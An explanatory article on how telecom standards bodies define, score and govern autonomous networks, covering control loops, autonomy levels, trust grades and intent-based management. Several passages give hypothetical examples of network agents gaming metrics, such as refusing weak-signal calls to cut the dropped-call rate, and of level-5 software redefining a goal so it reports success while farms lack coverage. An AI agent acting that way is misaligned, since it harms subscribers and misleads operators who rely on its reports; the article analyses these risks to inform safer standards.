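# Safety requirements in standards for autonomous telecommunications networks

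## What an autonomous network is and who writes its standards

An autonomous network is a telecommunications network that senses its own state, decides how to change its configuration and makes the change with little or no human input. Standards bodies agree on this but differ on what else the term includes. *Levels of autonomous network*, a specification from 3GPP, the partnership that standardises mobile systems, requires only that the network and its management software govern themselves "with minimal to no human intervention". *Study of ZSM Framework from Automation to Autonomy* (2026), from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), adds that the network learns from its environment and adapts its behaviour. This matters for safety because a system that keeps changing after approval is harder for an operator to vouch for.

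### The parts of a mobile network

Three parts of a mobile network carry traffic. The radio access network consists of the masts and base stations that exchange signals with phones. The transport network consists of the fibre and microwave links that connect base stations to the operator's central sites. The core network runs at those sites and is now mostly software. It checks each subscriber's identity, sets up calls and data sessions, tracks roughly where each phone is, and passes traffic to the internet and other operators. Separate management systems collect alarms and measurements from all three parts, store their configuration and send out changes to it, such as a new antenna tilt, a different signal strength at which phones move to the next cell, or a new route for traffic when a link fails.

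Operators tend to manage each part of the network as a separate "domain" with its own tools and staff, and the standards follow that division. In 3GPP's *Architecture reference model*, the radio network and the core each have a management domain that can run its own automatic control, and another domain handles matters that involve both.

The reasons for giving more of this work to software are complexity and cost. Networks contain many devices and serve many different kinds of customer, and 3GPP expects autonomy to make them cheaper to run. *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), a paper from the operator-led industry association NGMN Alliance, describes the limits of existing automation, which follows predefined rules and fixed workflows. When a fault falls outside the rules, staff have to reassess the situation and then change the workflow or write new scripts. A fault that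 crosses domains also needs several teams to coordinate by hand. Most operators are at level 2 or 3 on an industry scale from 0 to 5. Over the next few years, they hope to reach level 4, at which people mainly handle exceptions. NGMN sees agents as a way to provide the flexibility that existing automation lacks. An agent is software that perceives, plans and acts towards a goal, today often built around a large language model.

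### The control loop

Nearly all of these designs are based on the closed control loop, a repeating cycle of measuring, analysing, deciding and acting that runs without a person taking part in each cycle. Engineers often use a version called MAPE-K (monitor, analyse, plan, execute, plus knowledge). ETSI's *Closed-Loop Automation* (2021) builds its loop from the same pieces but calls the planning stage "decision".

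Suppose a match is about to start and the cells around a stadium are filling up. The monitoring stage collects counts of connected phones, data speeds and alarms from the base stations, and puts them into a common format. It can also use outside sources, such as a calendar of events. The analysis stage uses these data to identify when congestion began and which cells and users it affects. The planning stage then selects a response, such as moving some phones to neighbouring cells. The execution stage translates that response into commands for particular base stations and sends them in the right order. All four stages read from and write to the shared knowledge, a store of configurations, past measurements, past decisions and their results, so the next cycle can start from what the last one achieved.

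ETSI's specification allows a loop to measure one piece of equipment and act on another, and to control other loops. A loop can therefore make changes whose effects it doesn't measure.

The bodies describe the human role differently. ETSI's *Management Aspects of Closed Control Loops* (2025), a 3GPP specification published by ETSI, defines a closed control loop as one that operates "without any intervention from a human operator", except possibly in the initial configuration. The ETSI specification of 2021 describes it as important that people can still set and change a loop's goals, watch its performance, and approve or reject its actions. But a person cannot approve each action in a loop as fast as near-real-time radio optimisation, which NGMN Alliance puts at between ten milliseconds and one second per cycle. A person can still set bounds on such a loop in advance.

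### From automation to autonomy

ETSI's 2026 study, GR ZSM 021, distinguishes autonomy from automation by whether a system can cope with circumstances its designers did not foresee. A loop with fixed methods of sensing, analysis and decision works only in circumstances that suit those methods, and somebody has to redesign it when conditions change beyond them. An autonomous system does this redesign itself.

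The study's example is a customer who complains of stuttering video. If measurements along the traffic path also look wrong, an ordinary loop recognises the pattern and applies the prepared remedy. Key performance indicators (KPIs) are measured quantities, such as latency or dropped calls, that stand in for service quality. But the video can stutter while every KPI looks normal, which leaves the ordinary loop with nothing to respond to. ETSI proposes a second, "proactive" loop above it, which reasons about possible causes and rewrites how the ordinary loop decides and acts. The proactive loop also includes a function called choice-making, which selects the most suitable goal from a set.

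ETSI describes automation as "predictable and reliable" and autonomy as "adaptive but less predictable". This makes an autonomous system harder to approve, because testing the ordinary loop shows how the current version behaves, while the proactive loop exists to replace that version. The distinction between automation and autonomy is not sharp, however. The study acknowledges several competing interpretations, including one that treats autonomy as automation with some intelligence added. Its two-loop design is also a proposal for future architecture.

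### The bodies that write the standards

No single organisation writes all the standards. TM Forum, an association of operators and their suppliers, produced the scale from 0 to 5, a general framework, target architectures and an interface for passing on intents, which are statements of what the network should achieve. Many of its guides are available only to members, but NGMN Alliance's public survey of the field summarises the main ones.

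3GPP, the 3rd Generation Partnership Project, writes the specifications that make phones and networks from different manufacturers work together. Its network management working group, SA5, has specifications on autonomy levels (TS 28.100), intent (TS 28.312), closed control loops (TS 28.567) and the management of machine-learning models (TS 28.105). TS 28.100 classifies networks by their level of autonomy, but ITU's *Gap analysis for autonomous networks* (2024) points out that the specification provides no architecture for achieving autonomous operation.

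ETSI was a founding partner of 3GPP and republishes its specifications under slightly different numbers, so TS 28.567 becomes TS 128 567. ETSI also runs a group on zero-touch network and service management (ZSM), which writes an architecture for management across domains and specifications for the loops inside it. ETSI set up the group in December 2017, and the group's ultimate target is fully autonomous operation, according to *Unlocking Digital Transformation with Autonomous Networks* (Artigiani, Berghoff and colleagues, 2023).

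ITU-T is the standardisation arm of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. It issues Recommendations, including Y.3061 on the architecture of autonomous networks and Y.3060 on trust in them. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops internet protocols and publishes them as RFCs. RFC 8969 sets out a framework for automating network management with a common data-modelling language. For the radio network, the O-RAN Alliance specifies open interfaces and a controller that can host applications from different suppliers. Applications that act in near real time are called xApps, and slower ones are called rApps.

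The NGMN Alliance gathers operators' requirements and reviews the other bodies' work, but it does not set standards. In 2026 it found that work fragmented. It judged that 3GPP's autonomy levels stop at domain boundaries and that several groups are developing separate ways for agents to communicate. A safety requirement can go unaddressed in such gaps when each body assumes another is responsible for it.

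### What the documents commit anyone to

A technical specification contains requirements, but a document's title does not always reveal its type. The foreword to ETSI's edition of the closed-loop specification states that 3GPP uses "shall" for a mandatory requirement, "should" for a recommendation and "may" for a permission. Under early 3GPP drafting rules, a company has to conform to the normative parts of a specification only if it wants to claim compliance. ETSI's *Understanding standards* likewise cites the World Trade Organization's definition of a standard as something "with which compliance is not mandatory". Compliance becomes compulsory when a law refers to the standard or an operator writes it into a purchase contract.

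IETF documents use the same words slightly more strictly. Northwestern University's *Requirement Levels* reproduces the definitions, which allow an implementer to disregard a "should" for valid reasons, but only after understanding and weighing the full implications.

The choice between "shall" and "should" affects what a supplier has to build. In ETSI's closed-loop specification, the actions of closed loops "shall be logged" (clause 5.2), while decisions that a loop makes with AI "should be monitored" to support audit trails. A supplier can therefore claim that a product conforms if it logs all the loop's actions but does not monitor the AI decisions behind them.

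That document is a group specification, written by an ETSI industry specification group. According to ETSI's *Technical groups* description, such groups follow "streamlined" procedures rather than the structured approval process of a technical committee. A group specification can still contain requirements, but ETSI's drafting guidance bars "shall", and any other wording that implies a requirement, from group reports and technical reports. GR ZSM 021, a group report, recommends guardrails for agents, meaning rules or checks outside the deciding model that can block or limit its actions. Because this is only a recommendation, a product without guardrails does not breach it.

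ITU-T Recommendations are normative, but ITU calls them non-binding, and they become mandatory only when countries adopt them into national law. The ITU gap analysis is labelled "Technical Specification" on its cover, but a note inside describes it as informative. TM Forum, an industry association, publishes guides as advice, which operators may use to assess their suppliers. A paper from NGMN Alliance states what operators want and opens with a notice that "readers should not design products based on this document".

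### What can go wrong

Management software can change many cells quickly, so one bad decision can cause a regional outage. ETSI's study describes how a limited fault can spread through a signalling storm, in which an interruption disconnects many phones and they all try to reconnect repeatedly. Their requests can overload equipment and spread the failure. An autonomous system would detect that traffic was departing from its forecast and restrict the requests early. However, this means turning some phones away, and a badly chosen limit could block someone calling an ambulance.

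Emergency calls can also fail when a network's core goes down but its masts keep transmitting. A phone that has lost its own network will generally try any other for an emergency call, but one that still receives its network's signal may stay on that network even though it cannot connect the call.

People are less likely to notice unfairly degraded service than an outage. Software that saves energy by switching off quiet cells, or raises average speeds by favouring busy districts, can give a village poor service for months while the figures for the whole network improve.

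The village also shows why safety differs from reliability and security. Reliability is the network's capacity to keep performing its specified functions. Security is protection against people who attack or misuse it. Safety concerns harm to people, including harm that arises when every component works and nobody has broken in. Telecom documents often treat the three together. For example, NGMN Alliance's section on security and trust covers credentials and encryption alongside kill-switches and trial runs on a digital twin, a model of the live network. These are all useful, but strong credentials don't stop a properly authorised agent from pursuing a bad objective.

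### Three safety problems

Specification gaming means satisfying the stated objective or measure without achieving its purpose. Suppose an operator instructs an agent to reduce the share of calls that drop. The agent could refuse connections to phones with a weak signal, because a call that never starts cannot drop. The KPI would improve, but people at the edge of the cell would lose service.

Gaming occurs when an optimiser exploits a gap between what is measured and what is intended. The industry is already familiar with such gaps. NGMN Alliance notes that a network can meet the KPIs of each domain and still fail the service as a whole. ETSI compares writing objectives to instructing a cleaning robot. An employer could specify where to sweep, which kinds of dirt to remove or how the room should look afterwards. A network has many objectives at once, and ETSI considers it "still very difficult"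 to specify how a system should balance them.

Action-space drift is a change in the actions a system can take, or in what those actions affect, after the system has been approved. For example, an operator might approve a repair agent that can restart one base station through a supplier's tool. If the supplier later updates the tool so that the same command restarts every base station in the cluster, the agent could cut off a town's mobile service even though neither the agent nor its permissions have changed.

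In "action-space drift", the reach of each action grows, though the behaviour can stay exactly the same. The term is not established in these standards, and it does not appear in clauses 1 to 8 of ETSI's informative report GR ZSM 021 V1.1.1. The closest term in that report is "temporal dynamism", the appearance and disappearance of agents and their interactions over time, which clause 8 lists under possible future work. Section 4.4 of version 1.0 of the NGMN Alliance position paper uses two related terms. It does not define "agent drift", but the context is agents that act beyond their authority. "Policy drift" is the slow movement of an agent or the network away from a desired state. Unlike action-space drift, both terms describe behaviour that departs from a fixed standard.

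Continual learning means changing a model or agent from new experience after its deployment. For example, an operator might test a model in March that puts quiet cells to sleep at night to save power. During summer roadworks, the model could learn that a motorway cell carries almost no traffic after midnight and start putting it to sleep. When the road reopened, drivers would have no coverage from that cell until the model learned that traffic had returned. The operator would never have tested the changed model. NGMN acknowledges that an agent that passed a certification may no longer pass after it has adapted, and that the industry is still debating whether agents should modify themselves in live service. ETSI's study nonetheless recommends that the ZSM framework be able to update its knowledge through feedback and learning.

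## How autonomy levels are defined, scored and certified

An autonomous network level is a grade from 0 to 5 for how far software replaces people in operating a network. TM Forum produced the scale, and 3GPP has its own version in TS 28.100. Both divide the work into five kinds of task. Four match the stages of the control loop: awareness (monitoring), analysis, decision (planning) and execution. The fifth, intent, means turning a stated goal into detailed instructions, then checking whether the network achieved the goal.

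| Level | TM Forum's name | 3GPP's name | Intent | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual | Manual | People | People | People | People | People |
| 1 | Assisted | Assisted | People | Shared | People | People | Shared |
| 2 | Partial | Preliminary | People | Shared | Shared | People | System |
| 3 | Conditional | Intermediate | People | System | Shared | Shared | System |
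| 4 | High | Advanced | Shared | System | System | System | System |
| 5 | Full | Full | System | System | System | System | System |

The two organisations divide the tasks in the same way at every level. TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) adds a row for applicability, where levels 1 to 4 apply to "select scenarios" and level 5 applies to all scenarios. A scenario is one operating task in one part of the network, such as fault management in the radio network.

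When phones in a town keep losing signal, an engineer running a level 1 network works out that an antenna needs a new tilt, and software applies the change. At level 2, software also identifies the weak coverage and its cause, using rules that staff wrote. At level 3, it can also choose the new tilt, again using staff-written rules. At level 4, the engineer only sets a coverage target, and software determines how to pursue it and whether the network has met it.

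People keep some control up to level 4 by writing what 3GPP calls "control information", rules or policies that guide the software. These rules govern individual actions less directly as the level rises. At level 3 they cover how to choose an adjustment, and at level 4 how to interpret a goal.

The entry "shared" can mean that a person approves every decision or only reviews a few each week. 3GPP leaves this to be decided for each scenario, so people can have very different amounts of control over two networks that are both at level 3.

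ITU-T's counterpart is Recommendation Y.3173 (2020), a framework for evaluating the "intelligence levels" of future networks.

### Intent at levels 4 and 5

TM Forum and 3GPP both make the system responsible for intent at level 5, but they mean different things by it. In TM Forum's guide, machines at level 5 "will generate their own intents", or goals, and could decide, for example, how to rank customer experience against carbon footprint. 3GPP defines intent handling as translating and evaluating an intent that comes from an operator or customer. In its description of network optimisation, the system gains the ability at level 5 to generate the rules for that translation and evaluation. Under 3GPP's definition, an operator could still choose every goal of a level 5 network.

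Even under 3GPP's narrower reading, level 5 removes a safeguard. At level 4, people can specify the criteria that software uses to judge whether it has met a goal, whereas at level 5 the software sets those criteria itself. For example, if an operator asked for good coverage in a valley, level 5 software could define this as a strong signal on the main road and report success while the farms had no service.

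NGMN Alliance uses TM Forum's scale but describes a more ambitious level 5, in which systems would program themselves and create new agents to deal with unforeseen problems. A system could then add to its own abilities after an operator had approved it, which would allow action-space drift without any outside change. NGMN adds that operators may still need a way to steer such systems.

The definitions of level 4 differ too. TM Forum's includes "continuous learning", but clause 5 of 3GPP TS 28.100 V17.1.0 does not mention learning, so a system whose models never change could meet 3GPP's definition.

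TS 28.100 binds suppliers who claim conformance. For network optimisation at levels 1 to 3 in V17.1.0, the management system "shall" let an authorised user specify control information, including the rules for deciding on adjustments (clauses 7.1.4.1 to 7.1.4.3). The additional requirements for level 4 are left unspecified (clause 7.1.4.4), and clause 7.1.4 has no entry for level 5.

A note to 3GPP's table of autonomy levels gives decisions reviewed by a person the highest authority at every level, so they should prevail when a person and the software disagree. The note does not require anyone to review decisions, and at level 5 the whole workflow runs without human intervention.

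### From questionnaire to level

TM Forum sets out its scoring method in the document IG1252 and provides an evaluation tool, GB1059. According to its public guide, an assessor first chooses a scenario, which combines a service, a network technology and an operating task. The assessor then answers a questionnaire on the five kinds of task. Each question has a weight, and the weighted answers produce a level, which can be fractional.

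The guide gives two sample questions about fault management in the radio network. The first, on data collection, has a weight of 5%. An assessor selects option A if the system collects alarms and other data automatically, B if it does so under rules or templates that people have defined, C if people select which items to collect, and D if people collect the data using the system as a tool. The second question, on filtering out redundant alarms, has the same weight and similar options.

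If *w* is the weight of each question and *s* is the score for its answer, a simple way to calculate the level is:

level = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ, where the weights add up to 1.

The guide does not give the number of points for each option, so the example below uses assumed values of 4 for A, 3 for B, 2 for C and 1 for D. The weights and answers in the first two rows come from TM Forum's sample, and those in the other rows are invented.

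| Task | Weight | Answer | Points | Weight × points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness: collect data | 5% | B | 3 | 0.15 |
| Awareness: filter alarms | 5% | A | 4 | 0.20 |
| Analysis: find the cause | 30% (invented) | B | 3 | 0.90 |
| Decision: choose a repair | 25% (invented) | C | 2 | 0.50 |
| Execution: carry out the repair | 25% (invented) | B | 3 | 0.75 |
| Intent: interpret and check the goal | 10% (invented) | D | 1 | 0.10 |
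| **Level** | **100%** | | | **2.60** |

If the operator now lets software choose repairs on its own, the answer for decision changes from C to A, and the level rises by 0.5, from 2.6 to 3.1. The increase is the same whether the software chooses better or worse repairs than the engineers did, because the answer depends only on who chooses them.

Two dozen operators tried the tool in 2024. TM Forum had to refine the questionnaires after the first round to make the scores comparable. In the second round, fault management averaged 2.8 in the radio network and 2.5 in the core. Bain's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks* reports that 45 operators have used the tool since its launch.

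Operators use the tool to assess themselves, so staff can overrate their own work. In TM Forum's *Telco industry further standardizes autonomous network assessment*, Qian Bing, an R&D director at China Telecom, predicted that every operator would reach level 4 by 2025 if they assessed themselves without external review. Qian also wanted assessments to consider whether users' experience had improved, because a high level is of little use if the capability costs too much or nobody wants it.

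### Validations and adoption

TM Forum now offers an external check, the Autonomous Network Level Assessment Validation (ANLAV). Fierce Network's *TM Forum launches first industry validation for autonomous network progress* describes the service as independent. It is independent of the operator's own staff, but suppliers including Ericsson and Huawei worked with TM Forum on the evaluation method in 2024, and Ericsson has since taken part in several validations.

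The Danish network company TDC NET received a level 4 certification from TM Forum for a system that saves energy in its radio network. Converge Digest's *Ericsson and TDC NET achieve Level 4 autonomy certification from TM Forum* calls it the first level 4 certification in the world. The system reduced the energy needed to transmit a gigabyte by about 5% in the part of the network where it ran.

The Malaysian wholesale operator Digital Nasional Berhad (DNB) has two level 4 validations with Ericsson because each validation covers a single scenario. TelecomTV's *DNB and Ericsson secure TM Forum’s world-first validation of Level 4 autonomy* covers the first, for 5G service assurance, which means keeping a service at its promised quality. The second, for fault management in the radio network, followed in November 2026, as Tanner reported in *DNB and Ericsson expand Level 4 autonomy to RAN fault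 management*.

Australia's NBN Co, also working with Ericsson, received the country's first level 4 validation in June 2026. According to Telecoms Tech News (2026), it covers service assurance for a single service in the fixed wireless domain, which connects homes to broadband by radio. The system manages atmospheric ducting, a weather condition that bends radio signals and degrades the service. An AI agent turns a high-level intent into tasks, predicts degradation and isolates its cause. It then generates and carries out a fix, with automatic rollback. Ericsson stated that the system does this without human intervention "in the standard operational flow". The assessment confirmed the highest option in all eight capability areas, and the resulting level of 4.0 applies only to this scope, not to NBN Co's network as a whole.

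TM Forum continues to issue validations, but the published counts do not give a clear total. TelecomTV's *TM Forum accelerates industry momentum towards autonomous networks* (2025) reported 35 new certificates for 21 operator networks at TM Forum's Innovate Asia event that year. In June 2026, TM Forum reported 40 validations for 17 operators. TeleSemana's *TM Forum otorga más de 35 validaciones de redes autónomas* (2026) reported more than 35 awards at Innovate Asia in November. Adding these numbers could count some validations twice, because the June figure might include earlier awards and one operator can run several networks.

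In March 2026, TM Forum and the research institute CAICT agreed to let Chinese operators validate level 4 autonomy in live networks, according to Weekly Voice's *TM Forum and CAICT partner to enable live validation* (2026). China may soon add more validations as a result.

Whole networks are less advanced than the best scenarios within them. In a TM Forum survey cited by Telecoms Tech News, 21% of respondents operated at level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier. TM Forum reports that 81% of operators aim to reach level 4 or above by 2030. IBM's *Navigating autonomous networks* reports that 6% of operators have highly autonomous networks and projects that 22% will reach level 4 within three years. These surveys do not give a full breakdown by level.

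### Levels and the risk of harm

An autonomy level measures how much work people have handed over to the network, not how bad a failure would be or how often failures occur. Clause 4.3 of TS 28.100 V17.1.0 lists the scenario, the workflow and the management scope as the dimensions for evaluating a level. Management scope ranges from a single piece of equipment to several domains. A wider scope can mean wider damage, but 3GPP includes scope because autonomy is harder to achieve across domains.

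The severity of a mistake depends heavily on the scenario, even when two systems have the same autonomy level, such as 4.0. A mistake by an energy-saving system might leave some cells in sleep mode and a few streets without signal. A mistake by a system that changes the core network could stop calls across a country, including emergency calls.

TM Forum does have measures of how often things go wrong, but it keeps them separate from the level. One is the share of major network changes that succeed the first time. Its guide estimates the number of major faults that these changes cause as:

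major faults = (1 − first-time success rate) × number of major changes.

Suppose engineers make 1,000 major changes a year and 99% succeed, which leaves 10 major faults. The operator then automates the work, and the success rate rises to 99.5%. But changes now take so little effort that the software makes 5,000 a year. Major faults rise to 25, so customers have more outages even though the network has a higher autonomy level and a better success rate.

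Automation can also reduce failures. TM Forum's guide lists an 80% reduction in major network faults among the results at China Mobile, which put its overall autonomy level at 3.2 in 2023. Software plausibly avoids mistakes that tired engineers make, but the guide does not separate the effect of autonomy from that of other improvements. It also counts faults without measuring the size of those that remain.

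A defender could reasonably argue that the levels were never meant to certify a whole network as safe, since they apply to named scenarios and people remain available for whatever falls outside the standard flow. NBN Co's validation does not justify giving an agent free control of the core network. The research firm TeckNexus, which tracks 50 operators, found none that had removed the human reviewer from exception handling. TM Forum's target design for level 4 fault management also keeps human review of high-risk commands.

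However, this protection depends on where the standard flow ends, which the level does not define. Telecoms Tech News suggests asking what counts as non-standard, how often it happens and who is on duty when it does. Somebody or something also has to detect that a situation is non-standard. If the software misclassifies an unusual storm as ordinary ducting, it will apply its usual fix and not call an engineer.

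A scenario's boundary limits the agent's job, but the agent's actions may still have effects outside it. NGMN points out that an optimisation in one domain can affect another, and TM Forum acknowledges that a level 4 system may be unable to resolve conflicts between the objectives of several control loops. Two scenarios could each score 4.0 on their own and still interfere with each other when both are running.

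The reply also no longer holds at level 5, which covers all scenarios without human involvement. TM Forum expects that some operators may decide not to adopt level 5 in their live networks.

### Grading trust instead of autonomy

Operators also need a way to decide whether they can trust a system with the work they plan to hand over. In *Autonomous networks are one thing*, Pearce (2026) asks how much autonomy operators can safely give an agent if they cannot prove what it did or that it stayed within its limits.

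An ITU-T focus group has outlined a way to evaluate trust in autonomous networks. ITU's *Concepts and Principles of Trust for Autonomous Networks including IMT-2020 and Beyond* (2025) defines trust as a measurable degree of confidence in letting a network govern itself. (IMT-2020 is ITU's name for 5G.) The "trustor" is whoever has the authority to grant that freedom, such as an operator, and the "trustee" is the network or system that would receive it.

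The trustor starts the evaluation, preferably in a digital twin or another simulation of the commercial network. ITU recommends expressing the result as a percentage. The trustor considers this score together with more subjective factors and then chooses one of six grades:

| Grade | What follows |
|---|---|
| Fully trust | The system may run in all scenarios at all times until the next evaluation |
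| Highly trust | It may run in some scenarios at specific times |
| Tend to trust | It may run in only a few scenarios at specific times |
| Tend to distrust | The provider should make some improvements |
| Highly distrust | The provider should make critical improvements |
| Fully distrust | The provider should rebuild the system |

Unlike an autonomy level, a trust grade leads to a decision about what the system may do. An operator could trust an energy-saving agent at night but not during a festival. Permission lasts only until the next evaluation. ITU calls for continuous or periodic evaluation once the system is operating, so the trustor can restrict what the system may do if confidence falls. This would help with systems that change as they learn, provided the evaluations keep up.

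The percentage is the weak point because the ITU document does not specify what to measure or which scores correspond to which grades. It names five principles for a trusted network (accountability, equitability, explainability, robustness and safety) but does not prioritize any of them. Given the same evidence of excellent explanations but poor safety, an assessor who averages the five could choose "highly trust", while one who fails any system with poor safety could choose "highly distrust".

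ITU's scheme is not ready for use. The document leaves metrics and evaluation models for later work and reports no trials. ITU published it in September 2025, but the focus group had closed this part of the text to changes in November 2021, before operators began to experiment with agents built on large language models. The document uses "shall" in places, but it is informative, so no supplier has to follow it.

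NGMN's paper proposes a similar approach for individual agents, with reputation scores and autonomy that increases in phases. Operators have no common scheme for applying these proposals yet, and NGMN calls on standards bodies, suppliers and operators to converge on trust mechanisms.

A good record is limited evidence of safety because serious failures are rare. If an agent makes *n* similar and independent changes without causing an outage, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean changes, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. An agent that makes 200 changes a day would reach 3,000 in about two weeks, and at that failure rate it would cause an outage every five days on average. A good record on routine jobs is also weak evidence of how the agent would perform on critical ones, where conditions differ and a mistake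 would affect more people.

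## How an operator states its goals to the network

At the higher autonomy levels, an operator gives the network intents instead of commands. *Intent-Based Networking* (Clemm, Ciavaglia et al., 2022, RFC 9315) defines intent as a set of operational goals and outcomes "defined in a declarative manner without specifying how to achieve or implement them". It comes from the Internet Research Task Force, a research body that works alongside the IETF. The document is informational and the IETF does not endorse it, so it is not binding. 3GPP's definition is similar but explicitly includes constraints.

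### Intent, policy and configuration

An operator that wants good service at a hospital could ask for it in three ways:

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Set the antenna of cell 12 to a tilt of 4 degrees |
| Policy | When the load on cell 12 passes 80%, move some phones to cell 13 |
| Intent | Keep latency at the hospital below 20 milliseconds |

A configuration sets one value on one device. A policy is a rule that links an event and a condition to an action, so its author has to foresee the circumstances and choose the response. An intent specifies only the desired result, and the system works out the response.

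Clemm and colleagues point out that a policy does not specify the outcome it is meant to achieve. When two policies conflict, a person or logic outside the policies has to resolve the conflict. An intent does specify the outcome, but it is harder to check in advance. An engineer can read a policy and see what the system will do, whereas the same intent could lead to many different actions.

An intent also stays in force until someone withdraws it. RFC 9315 uses the term "intent drift" for when a network meets an intent at first and then gradually stops doing so. An inner control loop corrects this drift without human involvement. In an outer loop, people look at the results and revise the intent.

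### The parts of an intent

ETSI's *Intent driven management services for mobile networks* (2026) is the published edition of 3GPP's TS 28.312, version 19.5.0, and binds suppliers that claim conformance. Xu and Scott report in *3GPP SA5 intent-driven management for mobile network* (2024) that the first version appeared in June 2022. 3GPP has begun work on the next release. Its *Scenario specific Intent Expectations* (2026), an interface file for core network intents, is numbered version 20.0.0.

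In this model, an intent contains one or more expectations. Each expectation names an object, such as a radio network or a service, and lists targets for it. A target has a name, a condition and a value, as in "user throughput, greater than, 2 Mbps". A context has the same three parts but describes the circumstances in which a target applies.

3GPP explains why targets and contexts have to be separate. Suppose an operator wants fewer than 2% of radio links to fail when the load is above 50%. If the operator enters the load as a second target instead of a context, the system could try to raise the load above 50%.

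TM Forum also defines a way to state intents, using its intent interface, TMF921, and an intent ontology, TR292, a formal vocabulary for the concepts in an intent and the relations between them. 3GPP instead defines fixed classes with listed attributes, plus ready-made expectations for radio networks, core networks, edge services and maintenance. Annex C of TS 28.312, which is informative, maps TM Forum's expectations and reports to 3GPP's. In principle, an operator could accept a hospital's order in TM Forum's format and pass it to the radio network in 3GPP's.

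### One intent from request to report

Here is an invented intent for a hospital, with 3GPP's fields in plain words:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Label | Patient monitoring, Riverside Hospital |
| Purpose | Fulfil the intent |
| Priority | High |
| Object | Radio service for the hospital's monitoring devices |
| Object context | Location is the Riverside Hospital campus |
| Target 1 | Average latency, less than, 20 ms |
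| Target 2 | Average upload speed per device, greater than, 5 Mbps |
| Context for target 2 | Time is between 07:00 and 22:00 |
| Observation period | 15 minutes |
| Send a report when | Average latency rises above 20 ms |

**Translation.** The hospital probably asked for "reliable monitoring" rather than 20 ms. 3GPP allows a chain of intents in which a customer asks for a service, the service provider turns this into a request for network capacity, and the network operator turns that into requirements for coverage and speed in a named area. The management system then identifies the base stations that cover the campus and works out what changes to make, such as reserving capacity for the monitoring devices. 3GPP deliberately lets the supplier choose the method, which can be fixed rules, closed control loops or machine learning.

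The system acknowledges the intent and checks whether it is feasible, meaning that the system has the resources to meet it and that it does not conflict with other intents. An operator can also request only this check, before committing to anything. If the intent is infeasible, the system "shall" be able to give the reason and recommend what to do (clause 5.3.3.2). For instance, it might recommend lowering the upload target to 4 Mbps. If the intent is feasible, its state becomes "compliant", even though at this point the system has only found that it could meet the targets.

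During fulfilment, the system makes its changes and keeps measuring. When it determines that the targets are met, the intent's state becomes "fulfilled". If performance later falls below them, the state becomes "degraded" until the system recovers. If the system determines that it can do nothing more, the state becomes "fulfilment failed", and the operator has to modify or delete the intent.

A report at 2 p.m. might show an average latency of 17 ms and an upload speed of 4.2 Mbps. The latency target is fulfilled but the upload target is not, and the intent as a whole is degraded because of high load in one cell.

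The status in the report is the system's assessment of its own work, and TS 28.312 notes that whoever issued the intent may judge differently. To do so, they need the measurements. Clause 5.3.2.2 requires the system to be able to report achieved values, but the data model in clause 6.2.1.3.8 makes that field optional, so an operator would be wise to ask for it in the purchase contract. Clause 5.3.7.2 only recommends that the system be able to report which base stations it changed, so an operator could learn that latency is fine without learning what the system did to achieve it.

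### Hard limits and targets

The system treats the hospital's "less than 20 ms" as a target rather than a limit. Clause 6.2.1.3.3 of TS 28.312 V19.5.0 gives each target six attributes: a name, a condition, a value range, contexts, a way to select among the contexts, and a preference weight. None of them marks a target as one the system must never miss. When the system misses a target, it changes the state of the intent and reports the miss. It may also abandon the target for one with a higher priority.

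No standard could make latency a hard limit, because a digger can cut a cable whatever the software does. An operator can only set hard limits on the system's actions, and contexts provide some of these limits. In 3GPP's energy-saving example, the operator allows energy-saving actions only between 1 and 5 a.m., or only when the load is below 50%. This restricts when the system may act, but not which cells it may switch off.

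A firmer limit has to come from a policy or guardrail that operates alongside the intent. A policy could forbid the software from switching off the last cell covering the hospital, whatever its intents require. Clemm and colleagues suggest something similar for security, with intents at a "deeper" level that would override the others and that ordinary operations could not change.

Operators also leave objectives unstated. 3GPP gives the example of an operator that asks only for a 20% cut in energy consumption. The system could achieve this by shrinking coverage or serving fewer users. Under clause 5.3.9 of TS 28.312, the system "should" be able to list the possible outcomes with their side effects and ask the operator to choose. It "may" also infer an "implicit intent" from past intents and the state of the network, and point out that the operator probably cares about coverage too. These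 provisions address unstated objectives, a common cause of specification gaming. However, a supplier can conform without implementing them, and 3GPP has left the exact content of the side-effect reports for further study.

### When intents conflict

The operator's energy-saving intent may conflict with the hospital's, since switching off cells near the campus increases the load on the remaining ones. 3GPP treats two targets as conflicting if pursuing one worsens the result for the other. The two targets can belong to the same expectation, to different expectations in one intent, or to separate intents.

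The system "should" be able to inform the operator of a conflict and its resolution (clause 5.3.4.4). It can suspend an intent, propose a revised one, change when it carries out an intent, or fulfil a target in only part of the area. The operator can guide these choices by giving intents explicit priorities or listing expectations and targets in order of importance. If the hospital has the higher priority, the system can discard the energy target and leave the cells on.

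Priorities are easy to understand but crude. The system might give up a large energy saving to shave one millisecond off a latency that was already good enough. Utility functions allow finer trade-offs by scoring how satisfactory each outcome is. A simple one is a weighted sum:

*U* = *w*ₕ*u*ₕ + *w*ₑ*u*ₑ

Here *u*ₕ is the hospital's satisfaction, *u*ₑ is the satisfaction of the energy-saving intent, and the weights *w*ₕ and *w*ₑ add up to 1. The system scores each option and chooses the one with the highest total. In this invented example, satisfaction runs from 0 to 100:

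| Option | Latency | *u*ₕ | *u*ₑ | *U* if the hospital's weight is 0.7 | *U* if the hospital's weight is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all cells on | 15 ms | 100 | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| Switch off two cells | 19 ms | 90 | 40 | **75** | 55 |
| Switch off four cells | 26 ms | 0 | 100 | 30 | **70** |

With a weight of 0.7 for the hospital, the system switches off two cells and both sides do reasonably well. With a weight of 0.3, it switches off four, even though this misses the latency target and reduces the hospital's satisfaction to zero. This can happen because a weighted sum lets a large enough gain elsewhere outweigh any loss. To protect the hospital, the system would have to rule out switching off four cells before comparing totals.

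Utility values also need a common scale. TS 28.312 notes that milliseconds, megabits and joules may need normalising, and it allows whoever issues an intent to scale the result of its utility function. If customers could choose their own scales, a customer could gain capacity by inflating its scores, so the operator would have to control the scales. The requirements for utility functions in clause 5.3.8.3 are all recommendations.

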